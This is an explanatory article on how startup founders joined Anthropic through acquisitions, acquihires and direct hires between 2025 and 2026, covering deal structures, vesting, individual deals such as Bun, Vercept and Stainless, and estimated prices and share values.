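# Startup founders who joined Anthropic through acquisitions and acquihires

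## Which founders joined Anthropic, and by what kind of deal

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. Digital Journal's *Five things to know about Anthropic* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues launched it four weeks after they left OpenAI in December 2020. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

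Since August 2025, Anthropic has made deals for at least seven startups, and most of the deals appear to have brought in at least one founder. The startups' work ranged from running JavaScript code to researching muscle disease. Headlines use "acquires" for nearly all of them, which obscures the form each deal took. That form determines who gets paid, what happens to the customers, and how much it costs a founder to leave afterwards.

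### How founders end up at a larger company

An acquisition is the purchase of a company, through either its shares or its assets. A buyer who buys all the shares gets everything, including the product, the customer contracts, the debts and any lawsuits. The buyer may keep the product running, merge it into its own or shut it down, and only their contracts protect customers. The investors sell their shares too. They usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before the founders and employees, who hold common shares, receive anything.

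The preference matters most when the price is low. Suppose investors have put $50 million into a startup and own a quarter of it. If it sells for $40 million, on the usual terms they take the whole sum and the founders' shares are worth nothing. If it sells for $400 million, the investors do better by giving up the preference and taking their quarter, $100 million, which leaves $300 million for the founders and employees.

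In an asset purchase, the buyer chooses which assets to buy, typically code, patents and some contracts, and pays the startup rather than its shareholders. The startup, now a shell holding cash, pays its creditors, distributes the remainder to its investors and founders in the same order as before, and usually dissolves. Customers can fare worse than in a share purchase, because the buyer need not take on their contracts and the shell may have no staff left to honour them. The founders receive at most one payout on their old shares, and they negotiate their jobs with the buyer separately.

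An acquihire is a deal made mainly to hire a startup's team, with or without buying the company itself. The term describes the buyer's motive, so a deal can be both an acquisition and an acquihire. For example, a buyer that purchases a ten-person company and closes its product a month later has mostly paid for the team. In the simplest version, the buyer makes job offers to the founders and the engineers it wants, without buying the company or its code. The product then generally closes because no one is left to run it. The investors have sold nothing, so the buyer may pay the startup a fee, perhaps for a licence or a promise not to sue over the departures, and the investors recover what they can from that. The founders' old shares may be worth little, and most of their reward comes as salary and new shares in the buyer. This can cause conflict between founders and investors, because any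 money the buyer moves from the fee to the pay packages no longer goes to the investors.

Finally, a founder may just take a job at Anthropic, with no money passing between the two companies. The startup continues under whoever remains, goes dormant, or closes. The founder normally keeps the startup shares that have already vested and gives up the rest.

Vesting is the schedule on which employees come to own their shares, usually on condition that they stay at the company. A common schedule runs for four years with a one-year "cliff", before which no shares vest. On this schedule, an engineer granted 48,000 shares gets 12,000 on the first anniversary and 1,000 more each month after that. An engineer who leaves after eighteen months keeps 18,000 and forfeits 30,000. Founders' shares usually vest too, because investors insist on it.

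When someone buys a startup, the two sides negotiate what happens to the unvested shares. These may vest at once, or convert into the buyer's shares and keep vesting. A buyer that mainly wants the founders will often also put shares they already own on a new vesting schedule, so that they receive part of the price only if they stay for some years. The headline price is therefore a poor guide to what the founders have in hand, especially in an all-stock deal, where the buyer pays in its own shares instead of cash. Anthropic's shares had no public market when it filed to go public on October 26, 2026, so a founder who took them as payment earlier that year had shares with a value on paper but could not sell them on an exchange.

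### The deals from August 2025 to October 2026

"Unknown" stands where neither the announcements nor the press coverage discussed below settle the point.

| Date | What the startup made | Founders who joined | Founders who did not | Form of deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Humanloop: a platform for testing and monitoring applications built on language models | Raza Habib, Jordan Burgess, Peter Hayes | None known | Acquihire |
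| December 2025 | Bun: a JavaScript runtime, which executes JavaScript code outside a web browser | Jarred Sumner | None known | Acquisition |
| February 2026 | Vercept: Vy, an AI agent that operated a remote Mac | Unknown which | One, who had gone to Meta; others unknown | Acquisition |
| April 2026 | Coefficient Bio: AI for planning drug research and finding drug candidates | Samuel Stanton, Nathan Frey and Aris Theologis, if the whole team moved as reported | Unknown | All-stock acquisition, as reported |
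| April or May 2026 | Stainless: a generator of SDKs, the code libraries through which programmers call a company's service | Alex Rattray | Unknown | Acquisition |
| October 2026 | Opaque Systems: technology that lets AI use sensitive data while hardware protects it | Unknown | Unknown | Acquisition |
| October 2026 | Mithril Medicine: muscle-disease research done with Claude | Cody Tranbarger, presumably | None (a one-person company) | Acquisition, as reported |

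"Acquihire" is the better word for the Humanloop deal, though this classification is the one most open to dispute. Y Combinator's *Humanloop*, a profile by the startup accelerator that took the company in during 2020, lists its status as "Acquired" and its team size as 14. But Mergr's *Anthropic Acquires Bun*, an entry in a database of company purchases, lists Bun as Anthropic's first deal in software, in the United States and in California. Humanloop made software, and Y Combinator places it in San Francisco, so a purchase in August 2025 would have come first in all three categories. Databases do miss small deals, but the entry is consistent with Anthropic hiring Humanloop's people without buying the company.

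The Bun deal was clearly an acquisition, but its exact date is uncertain. Mergr dates the purchase to December 2. A day later, Orrick, the law firm that advised Anthropic, wrote in *Anthropic acquires Bun as Claude Code reaches $1B milestone* (2025) that its client "is acquiring" the company, so December 2 was probably the announcement date and the deal may have closed later.

Vercept's founders were researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, before they started the company in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic acquires AI startup Vercept to enhance Claude’s computer use features* (2026). Meta hired one of them away before Anthropic (2026) announced the purchase on February 25, as OODA Loop's *Anthropic acquires computer-use AI startup Vercept* noted, so the deal could bring Anthropic only the founders who remained.

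The names in the Coefficient Bio row come from the trade press. Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal* identifies Theologis as chief executive and co-founder, based on the startup's LinkedIn page. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Acquired Coefficient Bio In A $400 Million Deal (Report)* lists Stanton and Frey as co-founders and says the team is moving into Anthropic's healthcare and life sciences division. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* reports that the startup had fewer than ten employees, so the team very likely includes all three, though this is an inference from the headcount.

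Anthropic bought Stainless in a deal that resembled an acquihire. Palazzolo and Roof reported the negotiations beforehand in *Anthropic in Talks to Buy Developer Tools Startup Used by OpenAI, Google*. When Anthropic confirmed the purchase, it said it was bringing in the team from Stainless, whose founder and chief executive was Rattray. According to IT Brief UK, Stainless was to wind down its hosted products, including the SDK generator, but customers would keep the libraries they had already generated. The purchase date is an estimate based on PrivSource, another database of deals, which places Stainless between Coefficient Bio, bought in April, and a consultancy bought in May.

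Less information is available about the two October deals. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, reported the purchase of Opaque on October 19. Ten days later, the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi covered the purchase of Mithril Medicine in a Malayalam article that describes a one-person startup and names Tranbarger. Tranbarger presumably joined Anthropic, since it would be odd to buy a one-person company without hiring that person.

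Anthropic came close to an eighth deal, much larger than the rest. In August 2026, *Anthropic is reportedly in talks to buy Decart for $6bn* (Dina, 2026) described negotiations over an Israeli startup that appealed to buyers because it made AI run more efficiently. Dean Leitersdorf, Orian Leitersdorf and Moshe Shalev had founded Decart in 2023. *Anthropic hoppar av miljardaffären med startup* (Colliander, 2026), citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic withdrew in September after finishing its due diligence, the inspection of a target's books, technology and contracts that precedes a purchase. Neither company would comment. According to *Due diligence and move to US derailed Decart acquisition* (Globes, 2026), the obstacles included problems in the due diligence and Anthropic's insistence that the founders and top staff move from Tel Aviv to the United States. If Globes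 is right, the founders were a large part of what Anthropic wanted for its $6 billion, since a buyer interested only in the code would have cared much less where they lived.

### Founders at an affiliate, and founders hired directly

Some founders work under Anthropic's name but are not employed by it. *Anthropic’s enterprise venture has bought its second consultancy in four months* (Dina, 2026) describes Ode, a $1.5 billion venture that Anthropic set up with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman to sell AI implementation. Ode sends small teams of senior engineers into large companies to work out what AI could do there and build it. They use Claude where it fits and rival models elsewhere.

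Ode grew out of the purchase of Fractional AI, a consultancy that the still-unnamed venture bought in May 2026. Fractional ended an eleven-month partnership with OpenAI when the deal closed. Fractional's co-founders now run Ode, with Chris Taylor as chief executive and Eddie Siegel as chief technology officer, according to *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* (Millward, 2026). In August Ode bought Casper Studios, which specialised in fitting Claude into software that a client's staff already used. Jay Singh, who had founded Casper in 2022 after about six years at LinkedIn, joined Ode along with others from the company. The parties did not disclose the price.

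PrivSource lists the Fractional purchase among Anthropic's deals, but Taylor, Siegel and Singh took jobs at Ode, an affiliate with its own management and many other backers, including Goldman Sachs, Sequoia Capital and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Any Ode shares they hold are a stake in a services firm, not in Anthropic. Ode also had roughly 100 engineers before the Casper deal, and Dina reports that more than half of them had once founded startups. Counting founders who work at Ode would add fifty or more people to a table that names only nine who joined Anthropic.

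Anthropic has also hired founders directly, without acquiring their companies. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later started the AI education company Eureka Labs, announced in May 2026 that he had joined Anthropic to build a team for pre-training, the earliest stage of a model's learning. Ross Nordeen, a co-founder of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, joined the same month to work on computing power. CRN's *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (2026) presents both moves as recruitment and mentions no purchase of either company. Karpathy is probably better known than any founder in the table, but hiring him gave Anthropic no product to run or close and no investors to pay off. Meta hired one of Vercept's founders in much the same way.

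### The evidence

Information about these deals comes from the companies' announcements, press reports about money, and the founders' public work since. The companies write their announcements to please customers, staff and future shareholders. The announcements are reliable about the fact of a purchase and usually about who is joining, but much less reliable about why the startup sold or what else it might have done.

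Reported prices tend to come from anonymous sources. BioSpace traced the figure of around $400 million for Coefficient Bio to a single anonymous source at The Information. The journalist Eric Newcomer separately obtained a letter documenting the deal, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, so the figure is better supported than most. Anthropic and the startup's main investor declined to comment.

Public work records, such as code changes, research papers and product announcements, are the hardest of the three to embellish, but they cover some founders much better than others. Bun is open source, so anyone can look up who changed which line and when. A founder who went into drug research or internal infrastructure may have worked just as hard and left no public record.

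## What the companies and founders said about the deals

The founders of Humanloop, Bun, Vercept and Stainless all said that their companies and Anthropic wanted the same thing, as founders who sell to a larger company nearly always do. Shutdown dates, promises about licences and remarks about a startup's remaining cash are more useful, because customers and investors can check them.

### Humanloop

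Besides testing and monitoring their applications in Humanloop, businesses stored and revised their prompts there (the written instructions an application sends to the model).

Humanloop told its customers about the sale before it named the buyer. In *Tell HN*, posted on the programmers' forum Hacker News on July 17, 2025, BillinghamJ (2025) copied out an email that Humanloop had just sent its customers. Humanloop wrote that it had "entered into a process to be acquired" and that, as part of this process, it would close the platform on September 8, a little under eight weeks later. In a notice of August 13, Humanloop (2025) added that it had stopped all billing on July 30 and would partially refund annual subscriptions. It also pointed customers to a guide for exporting their data, which would become permanently inaccessible after the closing date. Customers whose applications fetched prompts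 from Humanloop each time they ran also had to rewrite that part of their code.

The August notice named Anthropic as the new home. *Anthropic nabs Humanloop team as competition for enterprise AI talent heats up* (Bellan, 2025) reported the same day that all three co-founders, Raza Habib (chief executive), Peter Hayes (chief technology officer) and Jordan Burgess (chief product officer), had joined Anthropic along with most of their team. Built In's *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic did not acquire Humanloop's assets or intellectual property. That report is much better evidence of an acquihire than a gap in a deals database.

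Mousicos (2025), in *Anthropic Acquires Humanloop, Bids to Strengthen Enterprise Strategy*, still wrote that Anthropic had acquired Humanloop, a few lines after writing that it had acquired the co-founders and most of the team. Humanloop also began its August notice with "Following our acquisition". If the report about the intellectual property is right, calling the deal an acquisition of Humanloop was imprecise. The deal's structure may also have changed between July and August, but Humanloop had already decided to close the platform by then.

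Humanloop's founders gave safety as their reason, writing on the company's homepage that their mission had always been "the safe and rapid adoption of AI" and that Anthropic was the best place to pursue it. Bellan's explanation was commercial: Anthropic wanted to strengthen its business with large companies. Both could be true, because the same tools serve both purposes. For example, an insurer that wants to use Claude on claims will first want to know how often it gets a claim wrong, and Humanloop's team had spent years building software to measure that.

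### Bun

Bun is a JavaScript runtime with other tools built in, including a test runner and a package manager, which downloads the code libraries a program needs. Jarred Sumner began it in 2021 because he was frustrated with a browser game that took 45 seconds to reload after every change. When Anthropic bought the company in December 2025, Sumner explained the decision to users in a long post, the fullest account any of these founders has given.

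Sumner began with Bun's finances. The company had raised $26 million, $7 million in a first round led by Kleiner Perkins and $19 million in a second led by Khosla Ventures, but had no revenue. Users kept asking whether Bun would still be around in five or ten years. Sumner admitted that "we raised $26 million" was a poor answer, because investors eventually need a return. Bun's plan was to sell cloud hosting one day.

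AI coding tools then changed Sumner's mind about what Bun was for. Bun can pack a JavaScript program into a single file that runs on a computer with neither Bun nor its older rival Node.js installed, so command-line tools built with it are easy to distribute. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses Bun this way, as do competing agents such as OpenCode. Sumner expected AI agents to write, test and deploy most new code before long. He thought the speed and predictability of the program running that code would matter more as the amount of code grew and people paid less attention to each line. He felt that building a hosting business at that moment was the wrong use of the team's time.

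Millions of people run Claude Code as a Bun executable, so, as Sumner said, "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks." Anthropic therefore has its own reason to maintain Bun, whether or not Bun ever earns anything. This is a better guarantee than goodwill, but it holds only while Claude Code is built on Bun, and it covers only the parts of Bun that Claude Code needs. For example, Bun's software for connecting to databases matters a great deal to someone running a web shop on Bun, but probably much less to Anthropic.

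When Sumner agreed to sell Bun, it had enough cash for more than four years, and its monthly downloads had grown 25% in October to 7.2 million. The idea of joining Anthropic came up on a four-hour walk with Boris, a member of the Claude Code team. After about three more such conversations, Sumner had the same conversation with many of Anthropic's competitors and concluded that Anthropic was going to win. Sumner could have stayed independent or pursued other buyers, so Sumner's reasons for choosing Anthropic deserve more weight than most.

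Anthropic announced on the same day that Claude Code had reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue in November, six months after its general release. Simon Willison (2025), an independent software developer, explained on a blog that this meant one month's revenue scaled up to a year, or roughly $83 million a month. Willison also noted that Claude Code had adopted Bun only that July. Anthropic said the purchase would make Claude Code faster and more stable, and that the earlier collaboration had produced Claude Code's native installer. Mike Krieger, then chief product officer, spoke of building the infrastructure to keep pace with growing demand for AI. One of Anthropic's most important products had depended on a small startup with no income, and the purchase removed that risk, though Anthropic did not put it so bluntly.

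Both companies promised that Bun would stay open source under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code if they keep the copyright notice. Sumner also promised that the same team would keep working on Bun full-time, that they would develop it in public on GitHub, and that it would remain a drop-in replacement for Node.js. Beyond the licence, Anthropic committed only to "continue to invest" in Bun. The licence promise is easier to rely on because Anthropic cannot take back code it has already released, and outsiders could continue developing it. Staffing is up to Anthropic, so Sumner cannot guarantee it alone. The promises also left the team free to rebuild Bun's internals, and Willison (2026) found that by July 2026 Claude Code was running on a version that Sumner had rewritten in another programming language.

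In a Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's purchase of Bun, one developer asked why the company needed to own a runtime when it could write a library and train its model to use that. Another replied that Sumner alone made the deal worth it for Anthropic. Sumner argued that joining would let Bun's team see early where coding tools were going and shape Bun to suit them.

Bun's users had a different worry, that Anthropic's needs would crowd out theirs. Sumner answered that the arrangement would probably resemble the one between Google's Chrome browser and V8, its JavaScript engine, but with more independence for Bun. The comparison is partly fair. A large company's engine can serve outsiders well for years, as V8 has for Node.js and the engine from Apple's Safari has for Bun itself. But Node.js does not compete with Chrome, whereas OpenCode competes directly with Claude Code. Sumner wrote that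 many of the ideas from working with the Claude Code team also help other AI coding products. That is surely true of making Bun faster, but it is less clear what happens when a rival urgently needs a fix that Claude Code does not need.

### Vercept

Vercept made Vy, a desktop program that could read the screen and carry out tasks, such as data entry or organising files, that users described in ordinary language or demonstrated. Anthropic was building the same ability, which it calls computer use, into Claude. Help Net Security's *Anthropic acquires Vercept to expand the capabilities of AI computer use* explains that this ability is attractive because it lets an AI model work inside live applications and solve problems that it could not solve with code alone. For example, a twenty-year-old accounting program may have no interface for other programs, so an AI agent has to click through its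 menus as a clerk would.

Vercept said its model outperformed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at finding the button or text field on a screen that matches a description. Mintz, the law firm that represented Vercept in the sale, writes that Anthropic sought the startup out, and quotes Anthropic's praise for a company "whose technical ambitions match ours".

Three of the five co-founders GeekWire identifies went to Anthropic: chief executive Kiana Ehsani, Luca Weihs and Ross Girshick. Matt Deitke had left for Meta in mid-2025, after Meta reportedly offered him $250 million over four years. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI and an early investor in Vercept, did not join Anthropic. Anthropic also took Vercept's technology and an unspecified number of its 20 employees. Vy's users got 30 days' notice that the program would shut down and a suggestion to try Claude's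 tools instead.

In their message to those users, Ehsani, Weihs and Girshick wrote that Vercept's mission had "found a bigger home" and cited Anthropic's work on safe and steerable AI. Etzioni called the outcome "sad" in a LinkedIn post, then told GeekWire by phone that after little more than a year, with so much traction and such a strong team, "we're basically throwing in the towel". Etzioni was pleased to have made money on the investment and wished the team well, but was unhappy with parts of the sale process. Seth Bannon, whose venture firm Fifty Years had led Vercept's first large funding round, replied under the post with a version of Theodore Roosevelt's "Man in the Arena", which honours people who attempt things over their critics. Bannon later disputed Etzioni's account of the process.

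In the LinkedIn post announcing the deal, Ehsani presented it as a decision about the mission rather than money. Vercept had a "comfortable runway and a successful product" and could have continued alone, Ehsani wrote, but it and Anthropic would then have built separate versions of the same thing. Ehsani said they could build it sooner together.

Etzioni and Ehsani agree that Vercept did not have to sell, but disagree about what it could have become. Neither is neutral. Etzioni had shares in Vercept and no job at Anthropic, so he lost out on any future growth that Vercept gave up, while Ehsani would continue the same work at a much larger company. The market favours Ehsani's view. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft were all building competing agents, and OpenAI had just hired the creator of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. A company of 20 people that had already lost a founder to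 Meta would have struggled to stay ahead of them for long. Still, Etzioni's disappointment is easy to understand if Vercept's model really was outperforming theirs at the central task.

### Stainless

Anthropic announced the purchase of Stainless on May 18, 2026, and Rattray (2026), in *Stainless is joining Anthropic*, told customers the same day.

Stainless sold a tool to companies that offer an API, an interface through which other programs use their service. Each customer wrote one formal description of its API, and Stainless turned this into SDKs (code libraries) for Python, TypeScript, Go, Java and other programming languages. Without such a tool, engineers have to write each library by hand and keep them all consistent. Stainless had generated every official Anthropic SDK since the early days of the Claude API. It also made connectors for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard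 Anthropic created for linking AI models to outside data and tools.

Those connectors were a large part of the stated reasons for the deal. Katelyn Lesse, Anthropic's head of platform engineering, said that agents "are only as useful as what they can connect to", and Anthropic wanted the Stainless team to improve Claude's connections. Rattray called Anthropic one of Stainless's oldest and closest partners, and said the team would keep doing the work it loved. That is only partly right, because the team was giving up the SDK generator to work on the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for developers. Neither company named any other founder or said how many staff moved.

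The shutdown began on the day of the announcement, when new signups ended and customers could no longer create new projects or SDKs. Rattray set no final date for the existing service and directed customers to a page about alternatives. Customers could modify their existing SDKs however they wished. In its own announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of companies "rely on Stainless" but mentioned none of these changes. A spokesperson confirmed the closure to reporters.

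Some of those companies compete with Anthropic. According to TechCrunch's *Anthropic has acquired the dev tools startup used by OpenAI, Google, and* (2026), Stainless's customers included OpenAI, Google and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Their libraries kept working, but a library goes out of date as soon as the API behind it changes. When OpenAI adds a feature to its API, its engineers can no longer update the description and let Stainless regenerate the code. They have to edit the library for each language themselves or find another generator, which is harder for a ten-person startup with SDKs in five languages than for OpenAI.

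TechCrunch pointed out that the deal took a key supplier away from Anthropic's competitors. Neither Anthropic nor Rattray gave that as a reason, though they probably wouldn't have said so if it were one. The harm to rivals was probably a welcome side effect rather than the purpose. Humanloop's platform and Vercept's Vy also closed, which can't have done much harm to OpenAI or Google, and a team that moves to new work cannot also run a service for hundreds of outside companies. However, Anthropic could have sold the generator to someone willing to run it, and it announced no plan to do so.

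### Opaque Systems

Opaque worked on confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is processing it. Companies routinely encrypt data on disk and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt it to work on it. An intruder who controls the machine, or a dishonest employee of the cloud provider, may then be able to read it from memory. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a protected area of memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so even the machine's administrator sees only scrambled data. The chip can also issue a signed record of which program is running in that area. A hospital could check this record before releasing patient files to an AI model in someone else's data centre.

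Opaque's platform ran on the confidential computing features of AMD, Intel and Nvidia hardware, according to Converge Digest. The company had recently turned to AI agents, and one of its products, Confidential MCP, added controls and hardware-backed checks to the connections between agents and their tools. Aaron Fulkerson, the chief executive, said that businesses could not tell whether an agent was still following the rules they had set, or prove it to anyone else. Anthropic faces the same problem with customers who want Claude to handle medical or financial records, and LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) gives the security of agents' work as Anthropic's reason for the deal.

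LeMagIT reported on October 14 that Anthropic was taking on both the technology and the teams in the Opaque deal. The Japanese security writer 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得*, also reports that Anthropic took on the team and that Opaque was moving to close its business. The deal looks like an acquihire, perhaps with a purchase of the technology.

Opaque had been expanding shortly before it closed. In May 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Opaque was acquiring another company, and listed ServiceNow, Accenture and Anthropic among Opaque's customers. Anthropic had thus used the products of Bun, Stainless and Opaque before it bought the companies, and knew from experience how good their engineers were.

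Some of Opaque's work may outlast the company. In July, Opaque announced that it was taking Confidential MCP and TRACE, its system for verifying what agents do, to two independent foundations. Imran Siddique, its chief platform officer, argued that no single company should own the means of checking whether an AI system can be trusted. Three months later the team joined Anthropic, whose own AI systems need such checks. 三村 reports that the open-source work will continue. Other companies can take part through the foundations, but the foundations will need engineers to replace any whom Anthropic moves to other projects.

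It is unclear which of Opaque's founders joined Anthropic. The company came out of a research laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, where one co-founder, Ion Stoica, is a professor of computer science. The engineers could have moved to Anthropic while Stoica stayed at the university.

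## What press reports and filings show about prices

Two of the seven deals have a reported price, both from unnamed sources: about $400 million for Coefficient Bio and at least $300 million for Stainless. Anthropic did not disclose what it paid for Humanloop, Bun or Vercept, and no price has become public for Opaque Systems or Mithril Medicine. The press also reported that Anthropic offered roughly $6 billion for Decart before it withdrew.

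### Humanloop, Bun and Vercept

Humanloop had reportedly raised $7.91 million from investors, Bun $26 million and Vercept $50 million. Vercept's seed round, its first substantial sale of shares, reportedly valued the company at $67 million. The amount a company has raised is a poor guide to its sale price, because investors paid for only part of the company, while a buyer pays for all of it, often years later, when the product may have taken off or failed. A founder who sells a tenth of a startup for $5 million has raised as much as one who sells half for $5 million, but the first company is worth $50 million on paper and the second $10 million.

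Anthropic offered about thirteen times the $450 million that Decart had raised. At the same ratio, Humanloop would have sold for around $105 million. If Humanloop's investors only got their money back, the price would have been $7.91 million. These figures are too far apart to give a useful estimate.

The amount a startup raised can help show who got paid when it was sold. Investors usually recover their money first, so if Vercept had sold for less than the $50 million it had raised, its founders would probably have received nothing for their old shares. They would have had little reason to agree unless Anthropic made up for it in their pay. Oren Etzioni's remark that he made money on his investment is the best clue to the actual price. Early investors seldom profit unless later ones at least recover their money, so the sale probably brought in more than $50 million. The price could also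 have exceeded the $67 million valuation, because later investors may have paid more per share.

Anthropic may have paid only a fee for Humanloop, plus the new employees' salaries and shares, so there may have been no purchase price for the company. Anthropic bought Bun itself, but Mergr lists no value for the deal. Buyers often price software companies as a multiple of sales, but that method wouldn't work for Bun, which had no sales. Sumner could still refuse a low offer because Bun had cash reserves.

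### Coefficient Bio

Coefficient Bio's founders started the company in the fall of 2025, about half a year before Anthropic bought it in April 2026. According to The Information's *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million*, it was developing a platform that would let AI plan drug research, manage the regulatory strategy for clinical trials and identify new drug opportunities. For example, a company with a promising molecule has to decide which disease to test it on first and what evidence regulators will want to see. These decisions now take experienced people months and a lot of reading.

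Co-founder Aris Theologis had held executive roles at the life sciences companies Evozyne and Paragon Biosciences. Nathan Frey, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, had been a research scientist at Prescient Design and Genentech. The Information does not mention Samuel Stanton, but it says the co-founders "include" Theologis and Frey, so its list may not be complete.

PrivSource lists a price of just over $400 million, paid entirely in shares, with the investment firm Dimension as the seller. Deal databases often copy from the press, so this entry adds little evidence beyond the anonymous source and the letter that Newcomer obtained.

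Coefficient Bio had fewer than ten employees, so Anthropic paid more than $40 million per employee. Investors take part of the price, though, and founders normally own far more of a company than the staff they hire, so what each person received could be far from that average. If outside investors had owned 40% of the company, nine people would have divided the remaining $240 million, an average of about $27 million each, with most of it going to the founders. Some of their shares may also have been subject to new vesting.

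Even so, $400 million is a very high price for a company that had barely begun. Anthropic was mostly paying for the team and what it had started to build, since a company that new can't have had much in sales or results. Meta reportedly offered Matt Deitke of Vercept $250 million over four years. By that standard, the price for a whole team and its software was not out of line with the market for AI researchers.

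### How much the shares gained

In an all-stock deal, the headline price is the value of the shares on the day the parties agree on it. Anthropic's shares then rose quickly.

In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. That month, current and former employees could sell shares at a valuation of about $350 billion. The two valuations imply about the same price per share, because only the $380 billion figure includes the $30 billion of new money. If Coefficient Bio's owners received their $400 million in shares at that price, they got about 0.1% of Anthropic.

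In May Anthropic raised another $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. The pre-money valuation, which covers the shares that already existed, was $900 billion, about 2.4 times February's $380 billion. The $400 million in shares would therefore have grown to about $950 million within two months of the deal.

Anthropic then priced its public offering at $83 a share on November 18, one day after its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) gave an expected range of $70 to $78. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that the price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. About $79 billion of that was for the new shares Anthropic was selling. Without them, the company was worth about $1.42 trillion, 47% more than after the May round.

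| Date | Value of Anthropic's existing shares | Value of shares worth $400 million in February |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $380 billion, after the funding round | $400 million |
| May 2026 | $900 billion, before the new money | about $950 million |
| November 2026 | about $1.42 trillion, before the new money | about $1.4 billion |

At the November price, the deal comes to more than $140 million per employee.

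This calculation depends most on the February share price. The two sides agreed on the deal in the spring, when Anthropic's revenue was rising from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Coefficient Bio's owners could have accepted a higher price per share, and so fewer shares. If the deal had used a price close to May's, the shares would have gained almost no value by May and would have been worth about $590 million in November.

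The calculation also leaves out any shares Anthropic issued outside its funding rounds. The company grants shares to employees and has sold convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Each new share makes the existing ones a slightly smaller part of the company, so the later figures are probably somewhat too high. They also apply only to people who kept all their shares. Existing shareholders often have to wait some months after a public offering before they can sell, so part of the gain may still be unrealized.

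### Stainless

The figure for Stainless is less certain because it was reported before the deal was final. On May 12, Palazzolo and Roof reported, again from one person with knowledge of the deal, that Anthropic was in advanced talks to pay at least $300 million. The next day, MT Newswires' *Anthropic in Talks to Acquire Stainless for $300 Million* (2026) relayed the report's warning that the terms could still change. Anthropic announced the purchase on May 18. The parties had little time to renegotiate in those six days, so the final price was probably close to the source's figure, but "at least" gives no upper limit.

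Investors had valued Stainless at $150 million in December 2024, so its value at least doubled in seventeen months. Even so, Stainless may have cost less than Coefficient Bio, which is odd for a four-year-old business with hundreds of customers. One possible reason is that Anthropic planned to shut down the SDK generator, so the income from those customers was worth little to it.

It is unclear from the reports whether Anthropic paid for Stainless in cash or shares. The form of payment could matter more to the founder, Alex Rattray, than whether the price was $300 million or $350 million. Ten days after the purchase, Anthropic announced a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. If Rattray and the other owners had taken shares at February's price, those shares would have more than doubled in value. If they took cash, they missed that gain but had money they could spend.

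### Decart

According to Globes' *Anthropic decides against $6b Decart acquisition* (2026), Decart's founders, Dean Leitersdorf and Moshe Shalev, had rejected a higher offer from the chip maker Nvidia. They and Decart's other shareholders preferred Anthropic's offer because it was in shares, which they expected to gain value from the coming public offering.

The $6 billion offer was about 50% more than Decart's valuation of roughly $4 billion in a May funding round that Nvidia led. The founders reportedly owned 64% of Decart, so their share would have been about $3.8 billion. At Anthropic's May valuation, they would have given up control of Decart for around 0.4% of Anthropic. They would have had little say in Anthropic, because it planned to give its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

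Whether $6 billion in shares would have beaten Nvidia's offer depends on the price at which Decart's owners would have received them. At the price from the May funding round, the shares would have been worth about $8.8 billion when Anthropic went public. But at the time of the talks, Globes reported an expected valuation of $2 trillion at the public offering. If the two sides had used that valuation to price the shares, they would have been worth about $4.5 billion when Anthropic went public.

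Anthropic withdrew in September, just after Nvidia completed its $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Globes, people in the market doubted that Nvidia would make another purchase as large as Decart. The founders may have lost both offers by holding out for Anthropic's shares. Bloomberg's sources thought Anthropic might still become a customer of Decart or invest in it, which would leave the founders running their own company.

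The failed purchase shows that a price reported during talks is only an offer. The Stainless figure was also first reported during talks, but that deal closed.

### Mithril Medicine and Opaque Systems

Cody Tranbarger, working alone at Mithril Medicine, used Claude for preclinical research on muscular dystrophy, a group of inherited diseases that gradually weaken the muscles. Preclinical research comes before human trials and includes choosing a biological target and testing candidate drugs on cells or animals. Most candidate drugs fail at this stage or later, so even promising results would have been hard to price.

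Coefficient Bio's price of $40 million per employee is a poor guide to what Tranbarger received. Coefficient Bio had experienced executives and scientists, a professional investor and a platform that other drug companies might use, while Mithril worked on one group of diseases. Mithril's price could have been anywhere from a token sum to many millions of dollars. If Tranbarger had no outside investors, it made little practical difference whether Anthropic called the money a purchase price or a signing bonus, because it went to the same person either way, though the tax and the conditions for keeping it could differ.

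Opaque was a larger company with products and well-known customers, so its investors would have expected more than a token payment. If Anthropic bought the technology rather than the company, Opaque's creditors would have had first claim on that payment.

### What the S-1 can settle

Anthropic's S-1 is the best source for checking the press figures, because auditors examine the annual accounts in it and the company is legally liable for false statements. Acquisitions can appear in the notes to the accounts, which describe significant purchases, and in a separate list of shares the company issued privately over the previous three years, including any it used to pay for other companies. An all-stock purchase of Coefficient Bio should therefore appear in that list, although the entry does not have to name the startup.

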